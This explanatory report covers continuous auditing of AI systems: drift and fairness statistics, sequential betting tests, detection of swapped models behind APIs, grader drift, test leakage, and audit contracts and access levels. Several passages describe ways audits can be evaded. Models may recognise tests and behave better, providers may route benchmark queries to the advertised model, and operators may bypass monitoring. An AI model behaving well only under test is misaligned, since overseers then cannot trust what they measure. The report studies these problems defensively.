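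One solution is to require both a large enough change and enough evidence that it is real. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting unusual ship movements, raises a drift alarm if the population stability index (PSI) reaches 0.25, or if it reaches 0.1 and a separate statistical test finds a significant difference.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single rare group can dominate the index and set off false alarms. The formula cannot be computed if a group's share is zero, so *Harbormaster* replaces very small shares with one in a million. With that substitution, a product category that was missing from the training data and now makes up 2% of sales would add about 0.2 to the index. Whoever receives the alarm should see each group's contribution as well as the total.

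### Relying on a supplier's status

Many systems contain parts from several companies. ETSI lets one company's assessment include an automatic request for a supplier's current status. The supermarket's system could query the software firm's, which could query that of the company providing the language model inside the ranking tool. If the model provider's status changed to non-conformant, the software firm and the supermarket would soon find out.

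A supplier's pass only helps if it covers the requirement the customer needs to check. The model provider might have passed a test for leaked personal data, but that doesn't show that the model ranks men and women fairly. The supermarket would need to know which version of the model the status covers, which requirements and limits the provider used, when it last measured them, and whether anyone outside the company checked the results.

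The specification has no rule for an upstream provider that reports nothing. This is a realistic problem, because when Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, none gave them any details. The safest approach is to record "unknown" as a separate result and never count it as a pass. The software firm could set a deadline for an answer and, if none arrives, downgrade its own status for every claim that depends on the model, so that the supermarket also learns about the gap.

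Software can detect a missing report if it has a schedule of when reports are due. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which includes a register of how often each assessment is due. The firm can also replace some of the missing evidence by sending the model its own test applications every day. These tests show how the model treats those applications, but not what the provider changed or might change next.

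Paul and Nandy propose a more modest check on upstream providers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the check confirms that this summary exists in machine-readable form. Deployers then document only the parts they control, such as their fine-tuning examples. This divides the work sensibly, but checking that a summary exists doesn't test how the model behaves today.

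### AuditMAI

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues, 2024) proposes an earlier design that starts from the auditor's questions. The auditor first defines the goal and the questions, then sets up the collection of the records needed to answer them. Software gathers those records while the system runs, and the auditor analyses them using reports, ready-made queries or new ones. The design supports this process with a library of audit questions, documentation standards and tools, and four software services, one for each step.

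The design came from two projects. In one, a federal agency used AI to extract information from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know how confident the system was about each type of information over time. In the other, small health companies shared patients' data through a common platform, and one question was whether the software had checked patients' consent before collecting their data.

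ETSI's method gives an auditor a verdict on requirements chosen in advance. AuditMAI has no comparable procedure for issuing and revoking a status, but its auditors can use old records to answer new questions, provided that somebody collected the relevant records. The two designs would work well together. However, Waltersdorfer and colleagues had built only part of AuditMAI, in a prototype called AuditBox, and left a full evaluation for later.

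### Evidence from trials

In the most informative trial, Paul and Nandy wrote 43 automated checks based on the AI Act, tried them on two companies' systems, and compared the results with a manual audit by legal and engineering experts. The checks found all eight problems the experts had found in a financial advice chatbot, and all four in a system that wrote marketing text. For the chatbot, the automated approach took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the manual audit.

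One of the problems shows why frequent checks can help. The chatbot looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents that staff rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the share of answers with invented content from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, although the model hadn't changed. The company held a manual audit every quarter, so the problem could have gone on for weeks before anyone looked, but an automated comparison of the document collection with the approved version detected the first rebuild.

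The 75% saving in labour is less certain. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged. The comparison does not separately report the time taken to write the checks or the number of false alarms. Paul and Nandy also tested their own framework, and on only two systems. The trial is good evidence that software can find known kinds of problems, but weak evidence of how much an ordinary company would save.

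Trials of the method behind ETSI's specification are more limited still:

- Knoblauch and Großmann report an earlier pilot with two services for exchanging sensitive data between banks and regulators. It ended with a certificate, but it concerned cloud security and not AI.
- *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) presents a proof of concept on a system that answers questions about medical images. It applied only part of the relevant guidelines for medical devices.
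- EMERALD, an EU project on continuous certification of cloud services, was still preparing its pilots in April 2025, according to CORDIS's *Evidence Management for Continuous Certification as a Service in the Cloud*, a progress report from the EU's research information service. AI certification was only a proof of concept.

Researchers continue to propose new designs. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the method to general-purpose models, and *Keeping AI in Check* (Brackmann) proposes a continuous ethics audit that nobody has yet evaluated.

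There is therefore little evidence that continuous checks help. None of these trials measured whether the checks reduced harm to users, or compared similar organisations with and without continuous checks. The results so far do not justify reducing other audit work.

### Problems nobody specified

The support assistant could give customers dangerous advice and still pass its privacy check every week. Knoblauch (2023), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, acknowledges that some important aspects of quality can't be measured. Paul and Nandy acknowledge a similar limit in their test for biased advice. The test compares eight features of the chatbot's answers, such as how cautious they are, across customers of different ages, incomes and backgrounds, so it will miss any bias that doesn't affect those features.

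More metrics would help only with problems that somebody has already imagined. A person can find others by regularly reading a random sample of outputs without a checklist. In a deep audit, the auditor can also go through complaints and incidents to identify those the automated checks should have caught. Each miss should lead to a new check or a written explanation of why software can't cover it. The auditor should also review the accepted risks, because ETSI's method leaves them out of the automated assessment.

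### Evidence under the operator's control

The company being audited usually runs the system, the measuring software and the logs, so it could alter the evidence. Knoblauch and Großmann's design addresses this risk by having an auditor inspect the set-up and take a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and settings. The measurement can then run in a sealed container, and the auditor's software checks the seal each time evidence arrives. Any change to the set-up requires a new inspection. Separate organisations carry out the audit and issue the certificate.

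These measures make it harder to tamper with a record, but they can't guarantee that the record was complete. A company could send its most sensitive tickets through a second system that bypasses the container.

Auditors therefore need to collect some evidence themselves. For the support assistant, an auditor could submit tickets containing made-up names and phone numbers, then search the summaries and logs for them. The auditor could also compare the number of logged tickets with a total from another source, such as the billing system. If customers paid for 50,000 tickets but the logs contain only 46,000, the missing 4,000 need an explanation.

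### Limits chosen to pass

A company can get a good result by choosing an easy limit. ETSI requires the company to justify each limit based on the system's intended use and setting, but in a self-assessment the company approves its own justification.

The way a company calculates a metric can matter as much as the limit. In the forecasting example, merging the four price bands into two would change the training shares to 50% and 50%, and the recent shares to 30% and 70%. The index would be 0.17, and the company would pass with the same data and limit of 0.20. An auditor has to approve the groups, the comparison period and the sampling method along with the limit, preferably before seeing any results.

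Paul and Nandy offer a partial remedy that applies to tests of how well a system resists attacks. The required pass rate is the higher of two numbers: a minimum based on published benchmarks or standards, and the rate the provider originally claimed minus an agreed drop. If the provider claimed 96%, the agreed drop is four points and the minimum is 90%, the system must score at least 92%. A provider that claimed only 85% would still have to reach 90%. The source of each number is recorded, so outsiders can challenge the numbers, but somebody still has to choose a suitable minimum.

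Deep audits should review every limit the company has changed since the previous audit, with the date and reason for each change. The auditor can recalculate past results under the old limits. If several results pass only because the limits changed, the conformity status has become much less informative.

### Decisions that need a person

Software can report that women's selection rate has fallen by four points, but a person has to decide whether that is acceptable and whether a new use of the tool counts as high-risk under the law. Paul and Nandy leave legal classification and organisational duties such as quality management outside their automated checks, and *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) also excludes organisational requirements. An auditor still has to interview staff to learn whether they feel able to report problems, and judge whether a proposed correction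 deals with the cause.

Someone also has to decide what happens to the system after a failed check. The forecasting firm gave itself eight days to correct its model, which may be reasonable when a bad forecast leads to unsold stock. If the ranking tool failed a fairness check, eight more days of use could deny hundreds of applicants an interview. ETSI requires every system to have a named owner with authority to accept or reduce its risks. That person should agree with the auditor in advance which failures will stop the tool immediately, because the pressure to keep it running will be strongest once recruiters are waiting for a shortlist.

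## Statistics for repeated tests

A statistical test has a known false-alarm rate, often 5%, but that rate applies to a single use of the test. Suppose an auditor uses a test with a 5% rate to check the ranking tool for a change every week, nothing ever changes, and the weekly results are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The auditor can expect 2.6 false alarms a year on average, or 26 if testing ten measurements each week.

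### Correcting for repetition

The simplest remedy is to divide the accepted yearly risk of a false alarm among the tests. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk over 52 weeks, each weekly test is allowed about 0.1%. The risk for the year then stays at or below 5%, even if the weekly results aren't independent. But each test now needs about 2.2 times as much data to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same change. The auditor could instead raise an alarm only after two bad weeks in a row. That cuts the yearly risk from 93% to about 11%, but it delays reports of real problems by at least a week.

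Monitoring software often tests again after every new result, which makes false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common test of this kind on streams of data in which nothing changed. The test examined a moving window of recent results, with a 5% limit on false alarms at each check. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checking, raised one in only 3%.

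### How much data a verdict needs

A pass can be meaningless if the test used too little data. ETSI's hypothetical support assistant passed its privacy check with a leak rate of 0.3% against a limit of 0.5%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for that rate at three sample sizes, calculated with the exact binomial method. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

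| Leaks found | Outputs checked | Measured rate | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 15 | 5,000 | 0.3% | 0.17% to 0.49% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.20% to 0.43% |

Finding three leaks in 1,000 outputs doesn't establish that the leak rate is below 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the company would find three or fewer leaks about a quarter of the time. Thirty leaks in 10,000 outputs is the same observed rate, but the larger sample puts the whole confidence interval below 0.5%.

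The result in the middle row only just passes, and the company couldn't count on getting it. If the true leak rate is 0.3%, a sample of 5,000 outputs will often contain more than 15 leaks by chance. At that rate, the company would need to test about 8,500 outputs to have an 80% chance of an upper confidence limit below 0.5%.

These figures assume that the outputs are independent. Ten summaries of the same customer's complaint may all leak the same phone number, so they provide much less evidence than ten unrelated summaries. For the same reason, Facchini's strictest test counted founder names instead of replies.

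An audit report should also give the smallest change that its test could reliably detect. Without it, "no change found" could mean that the model was stable or that the test was too weak to detect a change. Kaplan reviewed several earlier studies of drift in language models and found that none stated this figure.

If the support assistant produces 1,000 outputs a week, one week's outputs are too few to show whether it meets the limit. The company could keep a running total, but checking it every week is also repeated testing, which ordinary confidence limits don't account for.

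### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequential test in which an imaginary gambler bets that a system is unfair. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and places each bet before seeing the outcome. If the system treats two groups alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence of unfairness.

To test the ranking tool, the auditor could pair each male applicant with a female one in order of arrival. An outcome is 1 if the tool approves the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. After each pair, the auditor updates the stake:

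new stake = old stake × (1 + b × (man's outcome − woman's outcome))

Here b is the size of the bet. If b is 0.2, the stake grows by 20% when the tool approves only the man, shrinks by 20% when it approves only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. The auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the stake has to reach 20.

The auditor can check the stake after every pair and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. If the tool is fair, gains and losses cancel out on average, so the expected stake is always 1. This remains true across many audits of fair tools that each stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average stake would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, because no stake can be negative. The average can't be above 1, so at most 5% of fair tools ever set off the alarm, a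 result known as Ville's inequality.

### A worked example

Suppose the tool approves 60% of men and 50% of women. It approves only the man in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and only the woman in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Because the stake grows by multiplication, the speed of growth depends on its logarithm. With b = 0.2, the average gain per pair is:

0.3 × ln(1.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.8) = 0.0547 − 0.0446 = 0.0101

The logarithm has to reach ln(20), which is about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0101 gives an average of about 300 pairs, or 600 applicants. About half of audits finish within 230 pairs, while roughly one in ten takes more than 600 pairs. A conventional one-sided test would need about 305 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, but the auditor could look at the result only once.

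The best fixed bet for this gap is 0.2. With b = 0.5, the losses would outweigh the gains, and the gambler would probably go broke even though the tool was biased. If the gap were only five points, 0.2 would be too much. The best bet would be 0.1, and the test would need about 1,200 pairs, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the data required.

Since auditors don't know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues have software adjust b after each pair, using only earlier results. The bet can also become negative, so the test can detect bias in either direction.

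They also provide a version for rules that tolerate a small gap. It splits the stake between two gamblers, one betting that men have an advantage larger than the tolerance and the other that women do. The closer the true gap is to the tolerance, the longer the test takes. With a five-point tolerance, detecting a ten-point gap would take roughly four times as much data as with no tolerance.

In both versions, a stake that stays below the alarm level doesn't show that the tool is fair, because the audit may have too little data to detect unfairness.

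### Experiments and changing models

Chugg and colleagues tried the test on models trained with data on credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to find how large a gap chance alone would produce. They applied the permutation test to one batch of data after another, either using the same limit for every batch or halving the allowed false-alarm rate each time.

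The uncorrected version was occasionally faster than betting, but only when more than half of its audits of fair models ended in false alarms. The corrected version was usually slower. Betting stayed within its stated false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest method at a given rate. Chugg and colleagues didn't compare betting with other sequential tests, so the experiments support sequential testing in general more than this design.

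Another experiment switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test needed no modification and kept its false-alarm guarantee, while the false-alarm rate of even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded 10%. However, the betting test is guaranteed to detect a gap eventually only if the gap persists, so it could miss a bias that lasts two weeks and then disappears.

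A long period in which the tool is fair can also slow detection of a later gap. In the worked example, 400 pairs from a fair tool would typically shrink the stake to about 0.02. If a ten-point gap then appeared, the gambler would need about 700 more pairs to bring the stake to 20. Adjusting the bets reduces this delay because the software bets little while it detects no pattern.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts a new bet at every observation and adds up the stakes, so old losses matter less. It also learns what to look for as data arrive, which suits text and images. In the paper's experiments, it worked with as few as 30 examples from before the change.

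The alarm level means something different in this method. A level of 20 allows an average of one false alarm every 20 observations, which is too many for a daily check to be useful. To average no more than one a year, the auditor would need a level of 365.

### Audits with a limited number of queries

Many auditors can send a system only a limited number of queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a sequential test for this situation. The test has three possible results: the fairness gap is within the tolerance, the gap exceeds it, or the audit is inconclusive because the queries ran out.

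Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested models that predict whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. They allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between men and women and a maximum of 4,000 queries. "Equal rates" in the table compares how often the models predicted a high income for each sex. "Equal opportunity" makes the same comparison only among people who actually had high incomes. Each row covers two models, which they audited 20 times each. The last two columns are for audits that used only the models' decisions, and they count inconclusive results as wrong.

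| Measure and true gap | Average queries, decisions only | Average queries, raw scores | Correct, sequential | Correct, fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, 17 points | 191–215 | 75–77 | 100% | 100% |
| Equal rates, 9 points | 2,349–2,412 | 691–708 | 70–75% | 95–100% |
| Equal opportunity, 8 points | 2,492–2,751 | 2,512–2,717 | 20–30% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity, 1–2 points | 1,257–2,711 | 2,829–3,329 | 70–90% | 95–100% |

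The sequential test saved many queries when the gap was far above the limit. Near the limit, it was often inconclusive but rarely wrong. The fixed sample looks better in the third row than it should because it included all 3,362 relevant people in the test pool. Pitsiorlas and colleagues had used the same pool to define the correct answer, so the fixed sample couldn't be wrong.

With access to the raw scores behind the decisions, the auditor needed fewer queries to test for equal rates, but not reliably fewer to test for equal opportunity. This was also a different test, because it compared average scores instead of decisions.

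The stopping limits have no exact error guarantee, and the test wrongly failed one compliant model in two of its 20 audits. An auditor who has to defend a stated false-alarm rate would do better with the tolerance version of the betting test. The figures are still useful for planning. 500 queries might be enough to expose a severe bias but will seldom settle a borderline case, so the auditor and developer should agree beforehand that "inconclusive" doesn't count as a pass.

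### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Most deployers use a rented model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. Cheap tests can reveal when the model behind the API has changed, so the auditor knows when to repeat the expensive ones.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model, position by position. It found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

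Chauvin and colleagues used a cheaper signal to track 189 services hourly. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Even one further training step shifts these probabilities slightly. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, provided the probabilities.

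Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They searched for "border inputs", prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens even with its randomness set to the minimum. A tiny change to the model tips the balance, so one of the two tokens stops appearing. They found at least one such prompt for about three-quarters of 131 services. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the host Together AI had redirected a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

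These methods work best when every request goes to the changed model. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. A dishonest provider could likewise send only some requests to a cheaper model.

Two methods are designed for such mixtures. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses the advertised model's weights to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it, then counts the extreme cases. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers or strings, because models' answers to such requests follow recognisable patterns. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also identifies models from very short answers, but treats each service as running a single model.

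| Method | Queries and cost | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 answers, under $1 per audit | Typically detected an altered model 77% of the time |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | 1 query an hour, $0.14 a year | AUC 0.92 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | 15 queries an hour, $2.20 a year | AUC 0.90 |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 queries, under $0.16 plus a few minutes of computing | With 10% of requests diverted, detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms |
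| Zhang and colleagues | Set by a pilot study | With 30% diverted, detected 85% of cases on average; 1.7% false alarms |
| *One Token Is Enough* | About 120 queries | 10.6% false alarms and 10.6% misses |

AUC is the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results come from different trials, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 85% for Zhang and colleagues' method, for example, covers only pairs of models that their pilot study had shown to be distinguishable.

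Some of these error rates become unacceptable when a test is repeated. A weekly check with a 10.6% error rate would raise five or six false alarms a year. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked hourly, therefore reported a change only if the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

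The methods also differ in what they count as a change. Zhang and colleagues' test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because the providers had compressed it or run it on different software. *API-TAIL* is designed to ignore ordinary differences in settings, but it can miss real substitutions. In one experimental setting, it detected none of the cases in which 10% of requests went to the previous version of the same model.

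The reference answers can go out of date too. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tests whether resellers provide the level of reasoning effort that customers pay for. In four rounds of tests about two weeks apart, the difference between effort levels varied at the original providers themselves. An auditor who relied on old reference answers could blame a reseller for a change made by the original provider. Querying the reseller and the original provider on the same day avoids this mistake.

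Passing one of these tests doesn't prove that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the sampled answers. A detected change may also be harmless. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a betting test that compares scores for a particular behaviour, such as toxicity. The test needed hundreds of prompts but detected almost 80% of even the subtlest changes the researchers made, with false alarms below 5%. An auditor could check for any change every hour at almost no cost and run a behavioural test only after an alarm.

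### When the grader changes

Companies often use one language model to grade another's answers. If the grades fall, the product may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter.

Li separates these explanations with a fixed set of "anchor" answers that people have already graded. The current grading model regrades one anchor after every few ordinary answers. Since the anchors never change, a growing gap between the model's grades and the human ones suggests that the grading has changed.

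Li tested this with 200 anchors and one regrading for every five answers. When a newer version of Google's Gemini replaced the grader, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and it never identified the product as the cause. But when Li made a simulated grader harsher, used only 50 anchors and regraded them a quarter as often, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the falling grades set off the product alarm long before the anchors revealed the change in the grader. An auditor who relies on automated grading should therefore ask how many anchors the company uses and how often it regrades them.

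### How repetition wears out a test

Repeated use can also make a test easier to pass. Every question sent through an API reaches the provider's computers, where the provider's staff may be able to read it. If the developer trains a later model on logs of these questions, or on web pages that contain them, the model may learn the answers. Its score then rises even if it handles new cases no better than earlier models did.

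This can happen without cheating. An engineer who learns that the ranking tool failed on career breaks will work on career breaks. Next year's score will improve, but weaknesses that the test doesn't cover will remain.

A dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. The cheapest change detectors are especially vulnerable because they send prompts such as the letter "x" every hour, which few real customers do. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that such a trick could produce detectable inconsistencies elsewhere.

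An ordinary product decision can disable a test. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there.

Some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it. Rewording the questions won't help if they still look artificial. The auditor can take real applications, change the personal details, mix them with normal traffic, and compare the results with how the tool treats similar real applicants. If the tool treats career breaks fairly only in the test applications, the auditor shouldn't rely on the test score.

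### Fresh and held-back questions

Auditors can limit leakage by writing new questions for each round, or by writing a large set at the start and holding some back for later rounds. Either way, results are less comparable over time, because one set of questions may be harder than another.

Suppose a model answers about 80% of 400 questions correctly in each of two rounds. If the questions are new each time, chance can shift the difference between the scores by about 5.5 points either way. If the auditor repeats the same 400 questions and 6% of the answers change between right and wrong, the margin is only about 2.4 points. Matching that precision with new questions would take more than 2,100 per round. But the smaller margin applies only to those 400 questions, not to everything else users might ask.

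*The Moving Target* (2026) applied a fixed set of 200 questions to successive versions of four families of open models. Scores moved by an average of 6.4 to 9.4 points from one version to the next, several times what the paper's model of chance variation predicted. But the study didn't try other sets of questions, so the shifts might have been larger or smaller with a different 200.

A mixed design keeps some of both advantages. The auditor writes one large pool of questions and randomly divides it into a fixed set, used in every round, and several held-back sets, each used only once. Random division makes the sets about equally hard. If the model later scores 90% on 200 fixed questions and 80% on 200 held-back ones, the gap is unlikely to be chance, and the fixed questions have probably leaked or influenced the developer's work. A five-point gap between sets of this size could easily be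 chance.

The auditor can compare the old and new versions of a model directly by giving the new questions to both on the same day, but this has to happen before the provider retires the old version.

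## Access, notices and reports between auditor and developer

An auditor can compare two versions of a model on the same day only if the developer announces the change in time and keeps both versions available. A lasting audit relationship therefore starts with a contract, agreed before any problems arise, that sets out who must report what to whom and how quickly.

### The contract

The EU's rules for platform audits provide a useful minimum. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the agreement between a platform and its auditor has to include:

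- a complete list of the obligations that the auditor will examine
- the auditor's responsibilities, and who may sign the report
- the contact points and procedure for requesting data
- the start and end dates of the work and the date of the report
- a procedure for settling disputes

The platform also has to describe its internal controls, with current and past measurements, and explain how it makes decisions and how its algorithms interact.

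The contract for a continuous audit also needs to say how long access lasts, when the developer must announce changes and incidents, who follows up the findings, and what happens if either side ends the contract. Without a termination clause, a developer that disliked a draft report could dismiss the auditor and nobody outside would know why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the kind of access that a developer's own employees have. To make developers more willing, it mentions exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such clauses may be reasonable for a first trial, but in a continuing audit they would let the company publish only the reports it liked. The auditor should therefore at least be free to announce that the work ended early.

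The contract should also state what kind of work the auditor will do. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes outside assessments that confirm a company's claims, add independent methods or supply missing expertise. An assessor who only reviews the company's methods can't vouch for its results the way one who ran separate tests can.

The companies that signed the White House accord have little guidance on any of this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open, and the first contracts will have to settle them.

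### AEF-1 and OpenAI's published terms

The nearest thing to a common standard for these contracts is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its conditions:

- **Access:** evaluators can at least send the model questions of their own choosing, and ideally examine its internals.
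- **Computing:** they have enough for repeated and exploratory tests.
- **Time:** they have enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Freedom of analysis:** they control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom helped write AEF-1, add that payment must not depend on the results and that evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.

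AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation. Adan and colleagues observe that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access, and they ask whether an evaluator could get that access on acceptable terms and keep it over time. For a continuous audit, the contract should therefore cover several model releases, and the developer should never withdraw access because of an unfavourable report.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors of unreleased models. The main terms are:

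- Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but OpenAI must first review and approve each publication in writing.
- Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, anything an assessor discovers by using them, and the terms of the agreement.
- In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.
- In the same excerpt, an assessor may disclose what a law or court requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let the other side take part in the proceedings.

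OpenAI also states that it offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the results.

The approval clause is hard to reconcile with AEF-1's freedom to present results. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports by several assessors. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. OpenAI also reported, in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that it has the final say over its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It said it shows evaluators its summaries of their work before publication.

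The definition of an unreleased model covers individual snapshots that the public hasn't received by the proposed publication date, which creates a problem for repeated audits. If an assessor finds a fault in an early snapshot and OpenAI releases a later one, the result for the early snapshot can remain confidential after the launch. Readers would then see that the released model passed, but not that the fault had existed or how well the correction worked.

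A compulsory audit needs different terms. Illinois requires developers to publish their auditors' reports with limited redactions, so giving developers a general right to approve those reports would conflict with the law. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

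### Standing access and the four assurance levels

The developer should open the auditor's accounts when the contract begins and warn the auditor before any permission expires. Otherwise every event review starts with a new round of legal and security approvals, and the change under review may go live before the auditor can log in. The auditor can easily check that the accounts still work by logging in to each system once a month.

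The access an auditor needs depends on how much confidence the conclusion should give. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the access at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety rules | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
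| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to important systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
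| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections of buildings at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible. They guessed that if companies and funders invested heavily, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

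They also concede that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other professions' standards, because the auditor relies so heavily on what the company says. Repeating the review doesn't solve this problem, since a developer could have one every quarter for three years and all twelve could miss the same undisclosed model.

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, which developers can reduce in three ways:

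- **Secure rooms.** The auditor reads the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and takes no copies away. American courts use a similar arrangement when one side in a patent case inspects the other's source code.
- **Controlled devices.** The developer lends the auditor a computer that limits what can leave the building.
- **Restricted teams.** Only named members of the audit team see certain information. Companies planning a merger use such "clean teams" and keep their members out of decisions in which the information would create a conflict of interest.

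Proposals differ on how closely a developer may watch the auditor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers monitor evaluators to check that they stay within the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing the tests, because staff who see the questions can prepare the next model for them. A workable compromise is for the developer's security staff to log which systems the auditor opens, but not the test questions or answers.

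In the contract, the company can also promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test questions without the auditor's consent. The auditor can check for training by putting unique strings of text in the questions and later testing whether a new model has learned them. A more technical solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor in which neither side can see the other's secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

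### A named contact on each side

Each organisation should name one person to send and receive notices, and a deputy to cover absences. They should exchange these names before the work begins and announce any replacement before the old contact leaves. Otherwise, a warning can go unread because it was sent to someone who has changed jobs.

A developer's contact can also become a gatekeeper. If every conversation goes through a member of the legal department, the auditor will hear only what that department wants to pass on. The contact should arrange interviews but not attend them all, and the auditor should be able to reach engineers and the board directly.

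### Notice of changes

The developer should notify the auditor when it decides to make a change, not when the change is ready. The notice period has to cover the auditor's work and any repairs. If the auditor needs one week to set up, three to test and one to write up the results, and the developer needs two weeks to fix a problem, the notice has to arrive at least seven weeks before release. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the contract could let the developer release them immediately, with notice to the auditor within one working day and a review afterwards.

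The auditor and developer need to agree on the form of the notice. If the developer announces only "performance improvements", the auditor has nothing to act on. This sample notice, with invented figures, is about the supermarket's ranking tool.

| Item | Change notice, 8 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| From and to | The software firm's audit contact, to the auditor and the supermarket |
| What changes | A newer language model replaces the one inside the tool; filters and scoring weights stay the same |
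| Reason | The model provider will retire the current version on 30 June |
| When | Test copy available on 15 March; first real applicant on 10 May |
| Validity conditions affected | The model version; similar selection rates across groups; no use of age |
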